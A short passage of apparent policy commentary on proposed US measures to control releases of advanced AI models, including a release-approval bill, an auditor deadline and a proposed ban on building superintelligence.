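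Still, some control over releases already exists. Another of the bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The competition premise is therefore a forecast about what companies and governments will do, and they could prove it wrong. Even if it were true, catastrophe wouldn't necessarily follow. An effective ban of the kind Sanders and Casar propose would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, whether safe or dangerous.
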